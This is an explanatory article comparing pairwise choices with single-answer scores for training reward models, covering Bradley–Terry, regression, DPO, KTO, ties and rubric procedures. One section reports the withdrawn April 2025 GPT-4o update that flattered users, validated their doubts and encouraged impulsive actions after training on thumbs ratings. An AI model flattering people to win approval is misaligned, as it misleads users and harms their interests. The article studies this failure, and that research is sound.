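Ten outputs form 45 pairs, and 1,000 form 499,500. *RankME* cites this growth as a serious drawback of comparison, but raters don't have to judge every pair. A formula can estimate each item's quality from a sample of pairs, just as chess ratings don't require every player to meet every other. *RankME* used a formula called TrueSkill, which updates its estimate of each system after every win, loss or tie. The resulting ranking matched the one from the workers' full judgments.

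*Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* finds that the number of comparisons must grow in proportion to the number of items to keep the average error per item constant. Ranking 100 outputs as precisely as 10 should therefore take about 10 times as many comparisons, although there are 110 times as many pairs.

This holds only if the developer chooses the pairs well. If raters compare the first output with the second, the second with the third, and so on in a chain, the estimated gap between the first and the fiftieth adds up the errors of 49 links. Comparing every output with one common reference works much better, because any two outputs are only two links apart. Shah and colleagues tested five ways of choosing pairs on Mechanical Turk, with 140 workers for each of three tasks. As they had predicted, comparing all possible pairs generally gave the smallest errors and the chain gave the largest.

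However, a common reference has to be similar in quality to the outputs. If it beats nearly all of them, the raters' choices will hardly distinguish a mediocre output from a terrible one.

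## What a model learns from each kind of judgment

A ranking covers only outputs that people have already judged, but a language model in training keeps writing new ones, so a reward model has to generalize from past judgments. Choices and scores give it different evidence, and choices alone can leave it unable to distinguish a good answer from one that is only better than bad alternatives.

### Rewards from choices and rewards from scores

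Most reward models that learn from choices use the Bradley–Terry model, which is very similar to Thurstone's. Given a prompt *x* and two answers *a* and *b*, the reward model gives each answer a number called its reward, written r(*x*, *a*) and r(*x*, *b*), and predicts that

P(*a* preferred to *b*) = σ(r(*x*, *a*) − r(*x*, *b*))

Here σ stands for the logistic function, not noise as before. The function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), turns any number into a probability. If *a* has a reward of 2 and *b* has a reward of 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers *a* is σ(1), or 73%. If the rewards are equal, it is 50%.

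During training, the developer adjusts the reward model to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. The penalty for each pair is

−log σ(r(*x*, chosen) − r(*x*, rejected))

In the example, the penalty is 0.31 if the rater chose *a* and 1.31 if the rater chose *b*. Training reduces this penalty by raising the chosen answer's reward and lowering the rejected answer's, most strongly when the model had given the rejected answer the higher reward.

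A regression model predicts the score itself. Bansal and colleagues rescaled their seven-point scores to run from 0 to 1, so that a 6 became 0.83, and trained the model to minimize the squared difference between its prediction and this target. For that answer, a prediction of 0.70 would give a squared difference of about 0.018. Each answer has its own target, so the model can learn from an answer without comparing it to another.

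Once trained, both kinds of reward model score one answer at a time. A model trained on choices must therefore apply what raters noticed in joint evaluation when it scores answers in separate evaluation. If raters often prefer the lease checklist that mentions repairs, the model has to learn to credit repairs when there is no other checklist to compare. This may be easier for the model than for a first-time rater, because thousands of training pairs can teach it what such checklists usually contain.

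### No zero point

Suppose we add a constant *c* to the reward of every answer to a prompt. The difference between two answers stays the same:

(r(*x*, *a*) + *c*) − (r(*x*, *b*) + *c*) = r(*x*, *a*) − r(*x*, *b*)

When a reward model is trained on comparisons, adding the same constant to the rewards of both responses to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choice or the training penalty, even if the constant differs between prompts. For example, rewards of 2 and 1 fit the raters' choices exactly as well as rewards of −98 and −99.

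This is harmless if the developer only wants to rank answers to one prompt, and it can be harmless in reinforcement learning too. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang and colleagues had a language model write four responses to each prompt. Their most successful training method compared each response's reward with the average of the other three, so adding a constant to all four rewards would not change the comparison.

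The constant added to every reward matters when someone needs to know whether any of the answers is acceptable. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proves that two sets of rewards can predict the same choices and lead to the same ideal language model, yet imply different levels of human satisfaction. Suppose a user's satisfaction with an answer is σ(reward), on a scale from 0 to 1. Two answers with rewards of 1 and 0 would give satisfaction of 0.73 and 0.50. Subtracting 3 from both rewards lowers these to 0.12 and 0.05, but 73% of raters would still prefer the first answer.

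Wang and colleagues' regression model typically predicted scores between 0 and 4, where 0 meant not helpful and 4 meant perfectly helpful. Their best Bradley–Terry model gave rewards between −33.50 and 2.654 on a set of test responses, and a reward of −5 can be interpreted only by comparing it with the rewards for other answers to the same prompt. A developer who is filtering training data can keep every response that the regression model scores above 3. With the Bradley–Terry model, the developer can keep the best of ten responses to each prompt, but all ten may be poor.

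*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning, advises developers to test a reward model on new choices and on the behavior it produces, instead of treating its raw reward as a measure of value.

Choices can supply a zero point if raters are free to reject everything. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) describes a reward model that treats "none of these" as an option and subtracts that option's appeal from the reward of every answer. The order of the answers stays the same, but a reward above 0 now means that people would accept the answer more often than reject it. This works only if developers keep the rejections. Wang and colleagues excluded them from *HelpSteer2-Preference* and later from *HelpSteer3-Preference*.

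### A fault in nearly every answer

Comparisons also reveal little about a fault that most answers share. Suppose a fault, such as a missing safety warning, occurs independently in a share *p* of answers. Two answers differ on it if one has the fault and the other doesn't, which can happen in two ways, so the share of pairs that differ is

*p*(1 − *p*) + (1 − *p*)*p* = 2*p*(1 − *p*)

| Answers with the fault | Pairs that differ on it | Pairs in which both answers have it |
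|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| 50% | 50% | 25% |
| 80% | 32% | 64% |
| 95% | 9.5% | 90.25% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

A comparison can show how much raters mind a fault only when one answer has it and the other doesn't. If 95% of answers have the fault, only 9.5% of randomly drawn pairs are of this kind. The share is the same if 5% of answers have it, but then nearly all the other pairs contain two sound answers rather than two faulty ones.

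A large dataset can still be used to estimate how much a common fault lowers reward, provided that raters notice the fault. If 95% of answers have it, about 95 of 1,000 random pairs will contain one answer with the fault and one without. If the fault lowers reward by one unit and the answers are otherwise equally good, raters should choose the sound answer in about 69 of those 95 pairs. A developer could then estimate the fault's effect with a standard error of about 0.23, compared with 0.10 if half of all answers had the fault. If every answer has the fault, its effect can't be estimated from any number of comparisons.

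Learning from scores also requires variation among the answers. Suppose no answer includes a warning and the average score is 3 out of 7. The missing warning may have lowered the scores, but so may dull writing or strict raters. A regression model would learn to predict scores of about 3 without any evidence of how raters would have scored an answer with a warning. Even if 5% of answers include a warning, scoring answers separately adds little variation, because the 1,000 pairs contain about 100 such answers and 95 of them already appear beside an answer without one.

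Scores can add more information when the fault depends on the prompt. For example, a chatbot might leave the warning out of every answer about medicines and include it in every answer about power tools. Two answers to the same prompt would never differ in whether they include the warning, so comparing them would give no information about its effect. Scores would still vary between prompts, and might average 4 for medicines and 6 for power tools.

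That gap reflects both the fault and the difficulty of the questions. If the missing warning lowers the rating by one point and the difficulty of medical questions lowers it by another, a reward model might attribute both points to the missing warning. It might even learn to penalize something harmless that is common in medical answers, such as advice to see a doctor. Comparing answers to the same prompt avoids this mistake, because the difficulty of the question is the same for both.

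Scores also measure quality in absolute terms. A developer who sees an average of 3 out of 7 knows that raters are dissatisfied, though not why. But raters see only one answer at a time, so they may well overlook an omission such as a missing warning.

Choices can also capture variation between prompts if developers compare answers to *different* prompts, because the constants then no longer cancel. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) reports that such comparisons produced better reward models, especially when answers to the same prompt were too similar. However, an existing reward model made the judgments in these experiments. It can easily compare a limerick with tax advice because it gives every answer a number, but a person may not know how to.

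### What a tie can mean

The Bradley–Terry penalty requires a chosen answer and a rejected one, so developers usually discard ties, which can remove much of the data. *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) used a fixed rule to compare answers to legal questions, and only 1,220 of 3,600 comparisons produced a winner.

When the documents provided did not contain the answer to a question, the rule compared responses only on whether they declined to answer. Two responses that both rightly declined therefore tied, as did two that both wrongly attempted an answer. Neither kind of pair reached the reward model, although the first showed good behavior and the second a serious flaw.

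Removing the tie option does not solve the problem. Wang and colleagues required raters to choose a response unless neither was valid, then averaged the three most similar preferences for each pair. The average rounded to zero in 22% of the samples, and they excluded those too. Some versions of the Bradley–Terry model can use ties, but they learn from a tie only that the two rewards are close, not whether both are high or low.

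Some tie labels are ambiguous. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) had native speakers of ten Indian languages judge answers from 30 models. Raters who saw two answers could choose one or select "Both are equal". They were told to use the tie only if necessary, such as when they could not analyze the answers or when both were garbage with no relation to the prompt, and to pick the better answer if both were good.

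A tie could mean that a rater found no difference, thought both answers were useless, or couldn't judge them. The researchers also recorded a tie when three raters gave three different verdicts. A rater who reports that both answers are garbage has made a clear absolute judgment, but it is recorded the same way as "I don't know". A separate button for two bad answers, like the one in NVIDIA's arena tool, would keep the distinction.

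Watts and colleagues also collected judgments of single answers, including whether each one contained made-up information. When people had marked both answers in a pair as containing made-up information, people comparing the two still chose a winner 53% of the time. GPT-4, as a judge, did so 87% of the time. Choosing can be reasonable, since one false answer may be less misleading than another. But a reward model trained on the choice learns only that the winner was better, not that both answers contained made-up information, which the single-answer labels record.

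The difference may come partly from how carefully people checked. Raters told the researchers that judging single answers was harder because they had to search online to catch made-up facts, while comparing answers did not require them to examine every aspect of each one. A comparison task that required the same searches might have produced more ties.

### Scores and choices from the same raters

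To find out which response scale trains the better reward model, researchers need both scores for and choices between the same answers. *HelpSteer2-Preference* provides both, along with how strong each preference was. Wang and colleagues trained versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on these judgments and tested the resulting models on RewardBench, a set of 2,985 tasks in which a reward model must give the higher reward to the better of two responses.

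| Training data and method | Accuracy on RewardBench |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness scores, regression | 93.0% |
| Choices, ignoring their strength | 91.5% |
| Choices, weighted by their strength | 92.7% |
| Scores first, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7% |

The best model trained only on scores and the best trained only on choices performed practically the same. The 0.3-point gap between them could easily be due to chance on a test of this size. Weighting the choices by strength made a bigger difference. A response that raters called "much better" then counted three times as much as one they called "slightly better". Wang and colleagues conclude that the format of the data matters little as long as the training method uses all the information in it.

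Scores and choices contained somewhat different information. In 45.5% of pairs where both responses had the same helpfulness score, raters still consistently preferred one of them. This may be why training on both worked best, and why the researchers had poor results in early experiments when they trained a Bradley–Terry model on choices derived from scores.

Models trained to read both responses together and name the better one reached 90.0% at most, and those that wrote a justification before the verdict did worse. At least for models of this kind, seeing both responses gave no advantage over scoring each one alone.

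The raters always saw both responses, so these results compare response scales, not evaluation modes. The raters also gave their scores just before they chose, which probably made the scores and choices more alike. RewardBench tests only whether a model picks the better response, so the regression model got no credit for correctly predicting whether either was good.

Later work gives some support to methods that treat answers individually. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* compares Bradley–Terry models with classifiers that learn to predict whether an answer is a winner or a loser without reference to a particular competing answer. The classifiers generally did better on two datasets, although the judgments again came from a reward model instead of people.

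### Reward models that win under their own format

RewardBench compares responses, and a different kind of test might favor a different reward model. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on scores and another on choices, then had people judge the results both by scoring them and by choosing between them.

GPT-3.5 Turbo supplied all the training labels, because the researchers had too few human judgments to train on. It scored about 24,600 answers from Alpaca-7B for $150 and compared about 46,500 pairs for $600. The researchers dropped the ties before training on the choices. Alpaca then wrote 64 answers to each of 553 new instructions, and each reward model picked the one it rated highest. People judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an older OpenAI model. Some chose between the two answers, and others scored each answer alone. A tie counted as half a win.

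| How Alpaca's answer was selected | Win rate when people chose | Gain over random selection when people chose | Gain over random selection when people scored |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.9% | – | – |
| By the reward model trained on scores | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| By the reward model trained on choices | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

Training on choices seemed about twice as effective as training on scores when people tested the systems by choosing between answers, but that advantage disappeared when people scored the answers instead. A developer who trained and tested with choices would therefore have reported a much larger improvement than one who tested the same system with scores.

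With 553 instructions, each win rate has a margin of error of roughly 4 points, so the 5.9-point lead when people chose is near the limit of what chance could produce, and the 0.7-point difference when people scored is well within it. Scores tie more often than choices, and counting each tie as half a win moves both systems' win rates towards 50%. This could shrink a real advantage, but it does not explain why the gain from training on scores hardly changed.

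Bansal and colleagues found the same pattern with a smaller reward model and GPT-3.5 Turbo as the judge. To check whether the training method was responsible, they turned the scores into choices and used the Bradley–Terry loss for both kinds of feedback.

| Training data and method | Win rate when GPT-3.5 Turbo chose | Win rate when GPT-3.5 Turbo scored |
|---|---|---|
| Choices, Bradley–Terry | 47.3% | 42.0% |
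| Scores, regression | 43.9% | 47.7% |
| Scores turned into choices, Bradley–Terry | 45% | 46% |

The reward model trained on converted scores still did better when the judge scored, so the different penalties cannot be the whole explanation. However, GPT-3.5 Turbo both supplied the training labels and judged the results, and a system trained on its choices should do well when it judges by choosing.

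The pattern became much weaker when the researchers trained Alpaca on the selected answers instead of selecting from 64 answers each time. Training on choices was then 1.3 points ahead when GPT-3.5 Turbo chose between answers and 1.0 point behind when it scored them. The experiments are a good reason to test a trained system in both formats. They provide little evidence about what a model would learn from *people's* scores and choices, because none of the reward models was trained on human judgments.

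### Learning from thumbs-up and thumbs-down

Developers can also train a language model directly on judgments, without a separate reward model. The best-known method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses pairs and makes the chosen answer more likely relative to the rejected one. Its implied reward for an answer is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only the difference between them, so the model doesn't learn whether the two answers were both good or both bad.

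That missing information can matter even when the training method ignores it. *AIR* (2025) compares DPO training on pairs with similar gaps in score but different overall quality, such as 9 against 7 and 3 against 1. Models trained on the high-scoring pairs scored 9.35 points higher on average across several benchmarks. The paper's explanation is that the differences between two competent answers give a clearer training signal than the differences between two poor ones. The high-scoring pairs may also contain better answers to imitate. Either way, a developer with only the choices could not have told the two kinds of pair apart.

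Ethayarajh and colleagues designed Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) to learn from single answers that carry a label of desirable or undesirable. Its name refers to prospect theory, in which Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point. KTO uses the same implied reward as DPO, here called r, and gives each answer a value:

- for a desirable answer, σ(β(r − z))
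- for an undesirable answer, σ(β(z − r))

The reference point z measures how far the trained model has drifted from the original on average, and β controls how quickly the value levels off. Training increases these values by pushing desirable answers above the reference point and undesirable ones below it. Making every answer in a certain style more likely helps little because it also raises z, so the model has to learn what distinguishes the desirable answers.

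DPO resembles joint evaluation, and KTO resembles separate evaluation, in the reference point each uses. In DPO, the reference point for an answer is the other answer the rater saw beside it. In KTO, it is what the model typically writes, much as a person judging a single answer might compare it with what is normal. The resemblance is only mathematical and does not show that people judge answers this way.

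KTO matched or outperformed DPO on models with 1 billion to 30 billion parameters. In one experiment, a model trained with KTO solved 53.5% of a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 40.0% for the same model trained with DPO. When Ethayarajh and colleagues kept only one answer per prompt, which halved the data, the model trained with KTO still solved 50.0%.

In a further test on a different dataset, using one answer per prompt reduced KTO's training data by 72%. GPT-4 preferred KTO's outputs to a set of reference answers 63.1% of the time, compared with 60.0% for DPO. The difference is within the margin of error, but matching DPO with so much less data is impressive.

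The experiments do not test whether a thumbs-up is as informative as a comparison, because the labels came mostly from existing preference data. Ethayarajh and colleagues labeled every preferred answer desirable and every rejected answer undesirable, which they describe as a naive assumption. Even when only one answer per prompt is used for training, its label still depends on how it compared with the other answer, so an excellent answer that narrowly lost counts as undesirable.

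Real thumbs ratings could also provide evidence of a shared flaw, for example if two users each gave a thumbs-down to different answers to the same prompt. Labels made from a pair cannot provide this evidence because they always mark one answer as desirable and the other as undesirable. So although KTO's results show that a training method does not need pairs, they leave open what a model would learn from people's separate judgments.

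Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO when the feedback already consists of good and bad labels, especially if one label is much more common. For pairs, they expect DPO to work better if the choices contain little noise and few contradictions. KTO learns little from answers whose implied reward is very far from the reference point. This protects it from some mislabeled examples, but it may also miss difficult examples it needs to learn from.

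*Aligning Diffusion Language Models via Unpaired Preference Optimization* (2025) extends KTO to language models that refine a whole passage in steps instead of writing one word after another. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* shows that for a model that only sorts answers into good and bad, KTO becomes a variant of logistic regression, a standard way to predict a yes-or-no label. This variant differs mainly by giving less weight to examples the model already classifies with high confidence and allowing different weights for good and bad answers.

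### The flattering ChatGPT update

The GPT-4o update that OpenAI released and withdrew in April 2025 is the best-known case of training on real users' judgments of single answers. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had trained it partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which the company considers useful in many cases because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

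According to OpenAI, several changes that had each looked beneficial alone combined to weaken the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. User feedback can favor agreeable answers, and the company thinks this feedback probably made the problem worse. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said the update had focused too much on short-term feedback.

The case is good evidence that optimizing for approval of single answers can be risky. It fits the prediction from Li and Hsee's work that flattery helps an answer more when people see it alone. But it is weak evidence that the single-answer format caused the problem, because the update also changed how ChatGPT used memory and more recent data, and OpenAI has not published a version of the training in which users chose between answers instead.

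Paid raters are also usually told to judge accuracy or completeness, but these users were not, so a user who pressed thumbs-up because they enjoyed the flattery was not misusing the button. People asked which of two answers they *liked* might have rewarded flattery too.

OpenAI's user tests before the launch weakly support the same conclusion. These tests normally cover side-by-side preferences as well as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the results looked positive overall. Some expert testers warned that the model's behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update anyway because users seemed to like it. It has not published the side-by-side results separately, so we don't know whether the people who compared answers liked the flattery any less.

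## Which format to trust, and procedures that combine them

When scores for single answers and side-by-side choices favor different answers, which result a developer should act on depends on what the judgment is for. The developer may want to know which answer users will enjoy, which is true, or which is safe to release, and users' reactions can settle only the first question.

### The case for comparison

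Comparison can stop people from picking an option that is plainly worse. In Hsee's dinnerware experiment, people who saw only one of two sets offered more for the one with fewer usable pieces. Raters could make the same mistake with an AI answer that contains everything in another answer plus one more correct and useful point. If they are judging completeness and score the fuller answer lower when they see it alone, the developer should trust the comparison. But one AI answer rarely contains the whole of another, so this argument applies to few real pairs. Comparison also may not fully correct the mistake. When Vonasch and colleagues repeated the dinnerware experiment, people who saw both sets had no clear preference for the larger one.

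Bohnet, van Geen and Bazerman (2012) ran a hiring experiment to test whether people rely less on gender stereotypes when they see two candidates together. The final version of their paper, *When Performance Trumps Gender Bias*, appeared in *Management Science* in 2016.

Some participants, the "employees", did two rounds of either adding up two-digit numbers, which people tend to associate with men, or finding words in a grid of letters, which people tend to associate with women. Men and women did about equally well at both tasks. Another role, "employer", was played by 554 participants, 80 of whom also served as employees for the other task. In the main experiment, each employer saw the gender and first-round score of either one employee or a man and a woman together. Employers could pick an employee they saw or take one at random from the pool, and they earned $1 for every correct answer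 that employee had given in the second round. They knew the average first-round score was 10, and the employees they saw had scored 10 or 9.

| Adding task | Chose the woman who scored 10 | Chose the man who scored 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Employers who saw one employee | 44% | 65% |
| Employers who saw both | 57% | 3% |

The other employers took someone at random. Employers who saw both people had three options instead of two, so guessing would have lowered each employee's share from 50% to 33%, a drop far too small to explain the fall from 65% to 3%. Across both tasks, about 51% of employers chose the below-average employee in separate evaluation, compared with about 8% in joint evaluation.

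The experiment is better evidence about performance than about stereotypes, because only the extra weight on past scores remained significant when Bohnet and colleagues put both effects into one statistical model. Evaluability doesn't explain the result well, because employers knew the average and could tell that a 9 was below it. Bohnet and colleagues suggest that comparison makes people reason more deliberately, or that a high-scoring woman beside a lower-scoring man gives them evidence against the stereotype.

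A smaller control experiment suggests that giving evaluators the information that matters can also reduce bias. Employers again saw one employee, but this time they learned the employee's second-round score, which determined the employers' pay. In the adding task, 35% of employers shown a man chose him and 41% of those shown a woman chose her. In the word task, the figures were 55% and 56%. Employers showed little sign of gender bias even without a comparison, although each group had only 23 to 33 people.

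Tripathi and colleagues found that a confident tone swayed model judges much more in comparisons than in separate scores, the opposite of what we would expect if tone worked like gender. Nobody seems to have run the equivalent test on people. Raters of AI answers also usually lack anything like the first-round score. For example, a rater can't learn from a second medical answer how often either chatbot is right. The closest parallel would be a reviewer who sees each program's test results when choosing between two programs.

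### What a user with one answer can notice

Chatbot users usually see one answer, but the people who provide the preference data usually see at least two. Distinction bias predicts that those people will reward some differences that users would never notice. The best evidence of this mismatch in AI outputs comes from Bansal and colleagues, who found that the measured gain from a reward model trained on choices was much larger when people compared answers than when they scored each one alone.

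Repeated training could make the mismatch worse. Suppose raters prefer an answer with five examples to one with four. Training then makes five examples normal, so in the next round raters compare five with six. Each step looks like an improvement to raters, who see both versions, but a user who sees only an answer with 12 examples may find it tedious. This is a prediction, though *From Approximation to Emergence* makes the general point that training a model on preferences can change which comparisons people make next.

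If the goal is an answer that users enjoy, scores from users who saw only that answer should normally count for more than a side-by-side choice. This does not hold for truth and safety, because users can like an answer that is false or dangerous. For example, a user might like a friendly answer that recommends mixing bleach with ammonia, but following it would expose them to toxic gas.

Users who see only one answer also compare it with other chatbots they remember. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes cast on Arena between May 2023 and August 2024. They used only pairs of models whose versions had not changed. Voters could pick an answer, declare a tie or call both answers bad. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by an average of 1.71 percentage points a month. In 14 pairs with many votes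 in both 2023 and 2024, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%.

Individual voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Chen and colleagues conclude that better models raised people's standards. The data did not include the prompts themselves, so harder prompts might explain part of the rise. But the trend fell only to 1.57 points a month after adjusting for the prompts' language, subject and difficulty, and for conversation length.

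If Chen and colleagues are right, a score for a single answer goes out of date. An answer that satisfied most users in 2023 might disappoint them a year later, so developers need recent ratings to predict how much users will enjoy an answer.

### How the choice of options can steer a verdict

In *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that neither format is reliable, and that comparison isn't necessarily better just because it gives people more information. People who see one option may ignore something important because they can't evaluate it, while people who see two may give too much weight to a difference that hardly affects anyone's life. Hsee's CD changers are an example of the second error, because most people don't know whether they could hear the difference between 0.003% and 0.01% distortion.

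Sellers can exploit both weaknesses. Conversable Economist's *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A* (2018), a blog post about the paper, quotes Sunstein on how they can do this. A seller showing one product should display good features that buyers can evaluate, and describe bad ones in terms they can't evaluate. A seller showing two should invite an easy comparison on a feature that sounds important, whether or not it is.

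A company could present a chatbot in the same way. A neatly organized answer would look good alone, and its omissions would be hard to spot. It might also win beside a competitor's answer by citing more sources, even if most of them are irrelevant. Products that fall short of people's natural reference point look better together than alone, according to Chicago Booth's *Weighing the Options*, so a company with a weak chatbot might benefit from showing it beside another weak one.

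This can happen without anyone intending it. Training on human judgments strengthens whatever raters reward, so a model can learn to give answers that are strongest in the qualities raters find easy to judge in whichever format the developer used.

Another of Sunstein's examples suggests a safety risk in comparing outputs side by side. When people each saw only one candidate for Congress, they favored the one who would create 1,000 jobs and had no criminal record. People who saw both preferred the one who would create 5,000 jobs but had a misdemeanor conviction. Suppose one AI coding assistant fixes five faults in a program but exposes a customer's password, while another fixes one fault and exposes nothing. A reviewer who sees only the first program will probably reject it if they notice the password. A reviewer who sees both might think the four extra repairs make up for the exposure. If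 exposing a password is never acceptable, the reviewer should check for that before comparing anything else.

Sunstein concludes that the right format depends on the goal. He thinks "global evaluation", which presumably means judging an option with the full range of alternatives in mind, would sometimes be much better but often isn't feasible. The procedures below can be seen as less demanding ways to get some of its benefits.

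### Six ways to combine the formats

| Procedure | What the rater sees | What the rater answers | Blind spot it addresses | Tests on AI outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anchored scores, side by side | Several outputs and a description of each range of scores | A score for each output | A choice doesn't show whether any output is good | Professional translators |
| Reference material | One output, with a range or examples | A score | Attributes that are hard to evaluate alone count for little | No direct test; consumer experiments support it |
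| Judging before comparing | Each output alone, then both | An assessment of each, then a choice | Style can outweigh a fault in a comparison | Model judges only |
| Rubric | One or more outputs and a list of criteria | A verdict on each criterion | An overall impression can hide an omission | Model judges, and a small study of users' preferences |
| "Both unacceptable" | Two or more outputs | A choice, or a rejection of them all | A forced choice hides shared flaws | Arena votes; the benefit for training only in a simulation |
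| Matched pairs | Two outputs that differ in the attribute under review | A choice or two scores | Comparison reveals nothing about a feature both outputs share | Model judges, for changes of style |

#### Anchors and reference examples

In a study by Zouhar and colleagues, translators scored translations on an anchored scale with several in view. Showing three at once saved time and brought different translators' scores closer together, but the translators marked fewer errors. The procedure is therefore better supported for scoring outputs than for finding faults.

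The meaning of a written anchor may change over time. "Acceptable to most users", for example, could mean something stricter each year if people's standards rise. A developer can correct for this by including the same reference outputs in every batch. Suppose raters reject 15% of the reference outputs in January and 22% in June, while their rejection rate for a chatbot's answers rises from 20% to 24%. Raters became 7 points harsher towards outputs that hadn't changed, so the chatbot has probably improved by about 3 points, even though its rejection rate rose by 4.

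Chen and colleagues tested a similar correction on 18 unchanged models. For each model, they used votes on pairs that did not include it to estimate how much harsher voters had become. Subtracting this estimate reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. The correction works only if raters become harsher towards all outputs to about the same degree, which seems to have been roughly true on Arena.

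When a reviewer sees only one output, a range can partly substitute for a second, as it did for the CD changers. But Sunstein's objection also applies here. Learning that 0.01% distortion is close to the worst on the market tells people how a machine ranks, but not whether they will hear the difference. Similarly, a reviewer of lease advice would learn more from a list explaining what can go wrong if each item is missing than from being told that most answers cover between 6 and 12 items.

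Reference material also does not always prevent poor or inconsistent judgments in separate evaluation. About half of the employers in Bohnet and colleagues' study chose the below-average employee even though they knew the average. In Zhao and colleagues' study, painting experts differed widely in strictness despite having example paintings.

#### Judging each answer before comparing

Jeong and colleagues found that model judges often identified a fault in a polished answer and chose that answer anyway. Their remedy, PrePair, has the judge write an assessment of each answer without seeing the other. The judge then reads both answers and both assessments and picks a winner. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts.

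| Judge | Deceptive pairs, ordinary comparison | Deceptive pairs, PrePair | Ordinary pairs, ordinary comparison | Ordinary pairs, PrePair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 54.2% | 60.7% | 61.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 67.2% | 64.1% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 80.9% | 67.9% | 65.3% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 69.4% | 69.5% |

In one deceptive pair, the instruction asked for an example of artificial intelligence. In an ordinary comparison, the judge chose a long list of applications over a single example, a robot vacuum cleaner, because the list was broader. When it assessed the list alone, the judge flagged that the instruction had asked for one example.

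PrePair helps weak judges a lot but barely helps GPT-4o. Jeong and colleagues report an average improvement of 24.48% across six judges on the deceptive pairs. This figure averages relative gains, so the weakest judges inflate it. The average gain in accuracy is about 11 percentage points, though this is uncertain because the paper gives two different starting points for one judge, a Llama model.

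Keeping the answers apart matters for some judges. In another version, the judge wrote a separate assessment of each answer but could see both. GPT-4o mini then scored 68.7% on deceptive pairs, 9 points below its result with PrePair, while GPT-4o scored 86.2% either way.

Nobody appears to have tested PrePair on people, and it would be difficult to copy exactly because a person who has just read answer A can't forget it, while a model can assess answer B without A in its input. A developer could have two people each assess one answer and a third compare them, but this would take about three times as many raters. To use fewer raters, the developer could have each one record a judgment of one answer before seeing the other, with half of the raters starting from each answer. That at least prevents raters from changing their first judgment after they see the alternative.

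#### Rubrics and what EvalAssist's users preferred

Raters using a rubric have to check every output for each item, so they can catch a flaw that all the outputs share, but only if the rubric's author thought of it. The study of IBM's EvalAssist shows how much a rubric depends on its author.

In EvalAssist, users write the criteria, and a model judge either applies them to each output separately or compares the outputs in pairs. Ashktorab and colleagues asked 15 IBM employees with experience of evaluating models to try both methods on three tasks: article summaries, invitations to an office party, and a chatbot's answers about company policy. Seven preferred separate assessment, four preferred comparison, and the other four said it depended or they would combine the two.

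People who preferred separate assessment said it gave them more control and a clearer account of each output. One person pointed out that "if we have all bad outputs, we would still have some ordering". People who preferred comparison found it easier to write one sentence than a full rubric, especially for something as abstract as a good summary. One person who wanted both formats would use rubrics to check compliance and comparison to find the best output.

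Participants also rated the judge's explanations as more helpful in separate assessment, by 0.73 points on a five-point scale, but the screen for that method made the explanations easier to find. Their trust in the judge did not differ significantly between the methods. Ashktorab and colleagues report that more than 700 people at IBM have used the tool, but the preferences come from much smaller studies. Those preferences concern how to instruct a model judge, so they don't show which method is more accurate or which one people would prefer when judging outputs themselves.

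The rubrics varied widely. For an "inclusive" invitation, some participants required the email to mention many cultures' holidays, while others required it to mention none. A rubric at least makes that disagreement visible, whereas two people who score inclusiveness from 1 to 5 might never discover that they mean opposite things by it.

Participants also tended to fit their criteria too closely to the outputs in front of them, for example by requiring a summary to mention details from one article. Yet people find it hard to write criteria before seeing any outputs. A sensible compromise would be to write the rubric while comparing varied outputs side by side, then apply it to new outputs one at a time. Ashktorab and colleagues recommend showing more varied examples to people who write criteria, but they did not test this two-step procedure.

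A little evidence suggests that rubrics make model judges more accurate. When Jeong and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo write its own criteria for each instruction before comparing the answers, its accuracy on deceptive pairs rose from 36.1% to 53.9%. Adding PrePair raised it to 58.3%. GPT-3.5 Turbo is a weak judge with a lot of room to improve, so a current model would probably gain less.

#### Permission to reject both

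A "both unacceptable" button adds an absolute judgment to a comparison with almost no extra effort. People do use such options. In a study by Bohnet and colleagues, 37% of the employers who saw two employees rejected both and took someone at random.

*Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* tests what a reward model can gain from these rejections, but only in a simulation. A small language model continued film reviews, and a program that detects positive sentiment served as the rater. For each pair of continuations, the program picked one or rejected both. The researchers then used the resulting reward model to select continuations for 1,000 new prompts.

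With one continuation per prompt, the reward model approved 104 unacceptable continuations. When it selected the best of 32, the number rose to 210, although average quality improved. More attempts give a bad continuation more chances to get a high score. The researchers then raised the score needed for approval and generated continuations in two batches of 16, skipping the second batch if the first contained one that was good enough. These changes cut the number of wrong approvals to 63.

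That 70% reduction shows the value of a strict threshold, which the developer could set because rejections had given the rewards a zero point. The figure does not come from comparing reward models trained with and without rejections, and the ratings came from a sentiment detector, which is much more consistent than a person.

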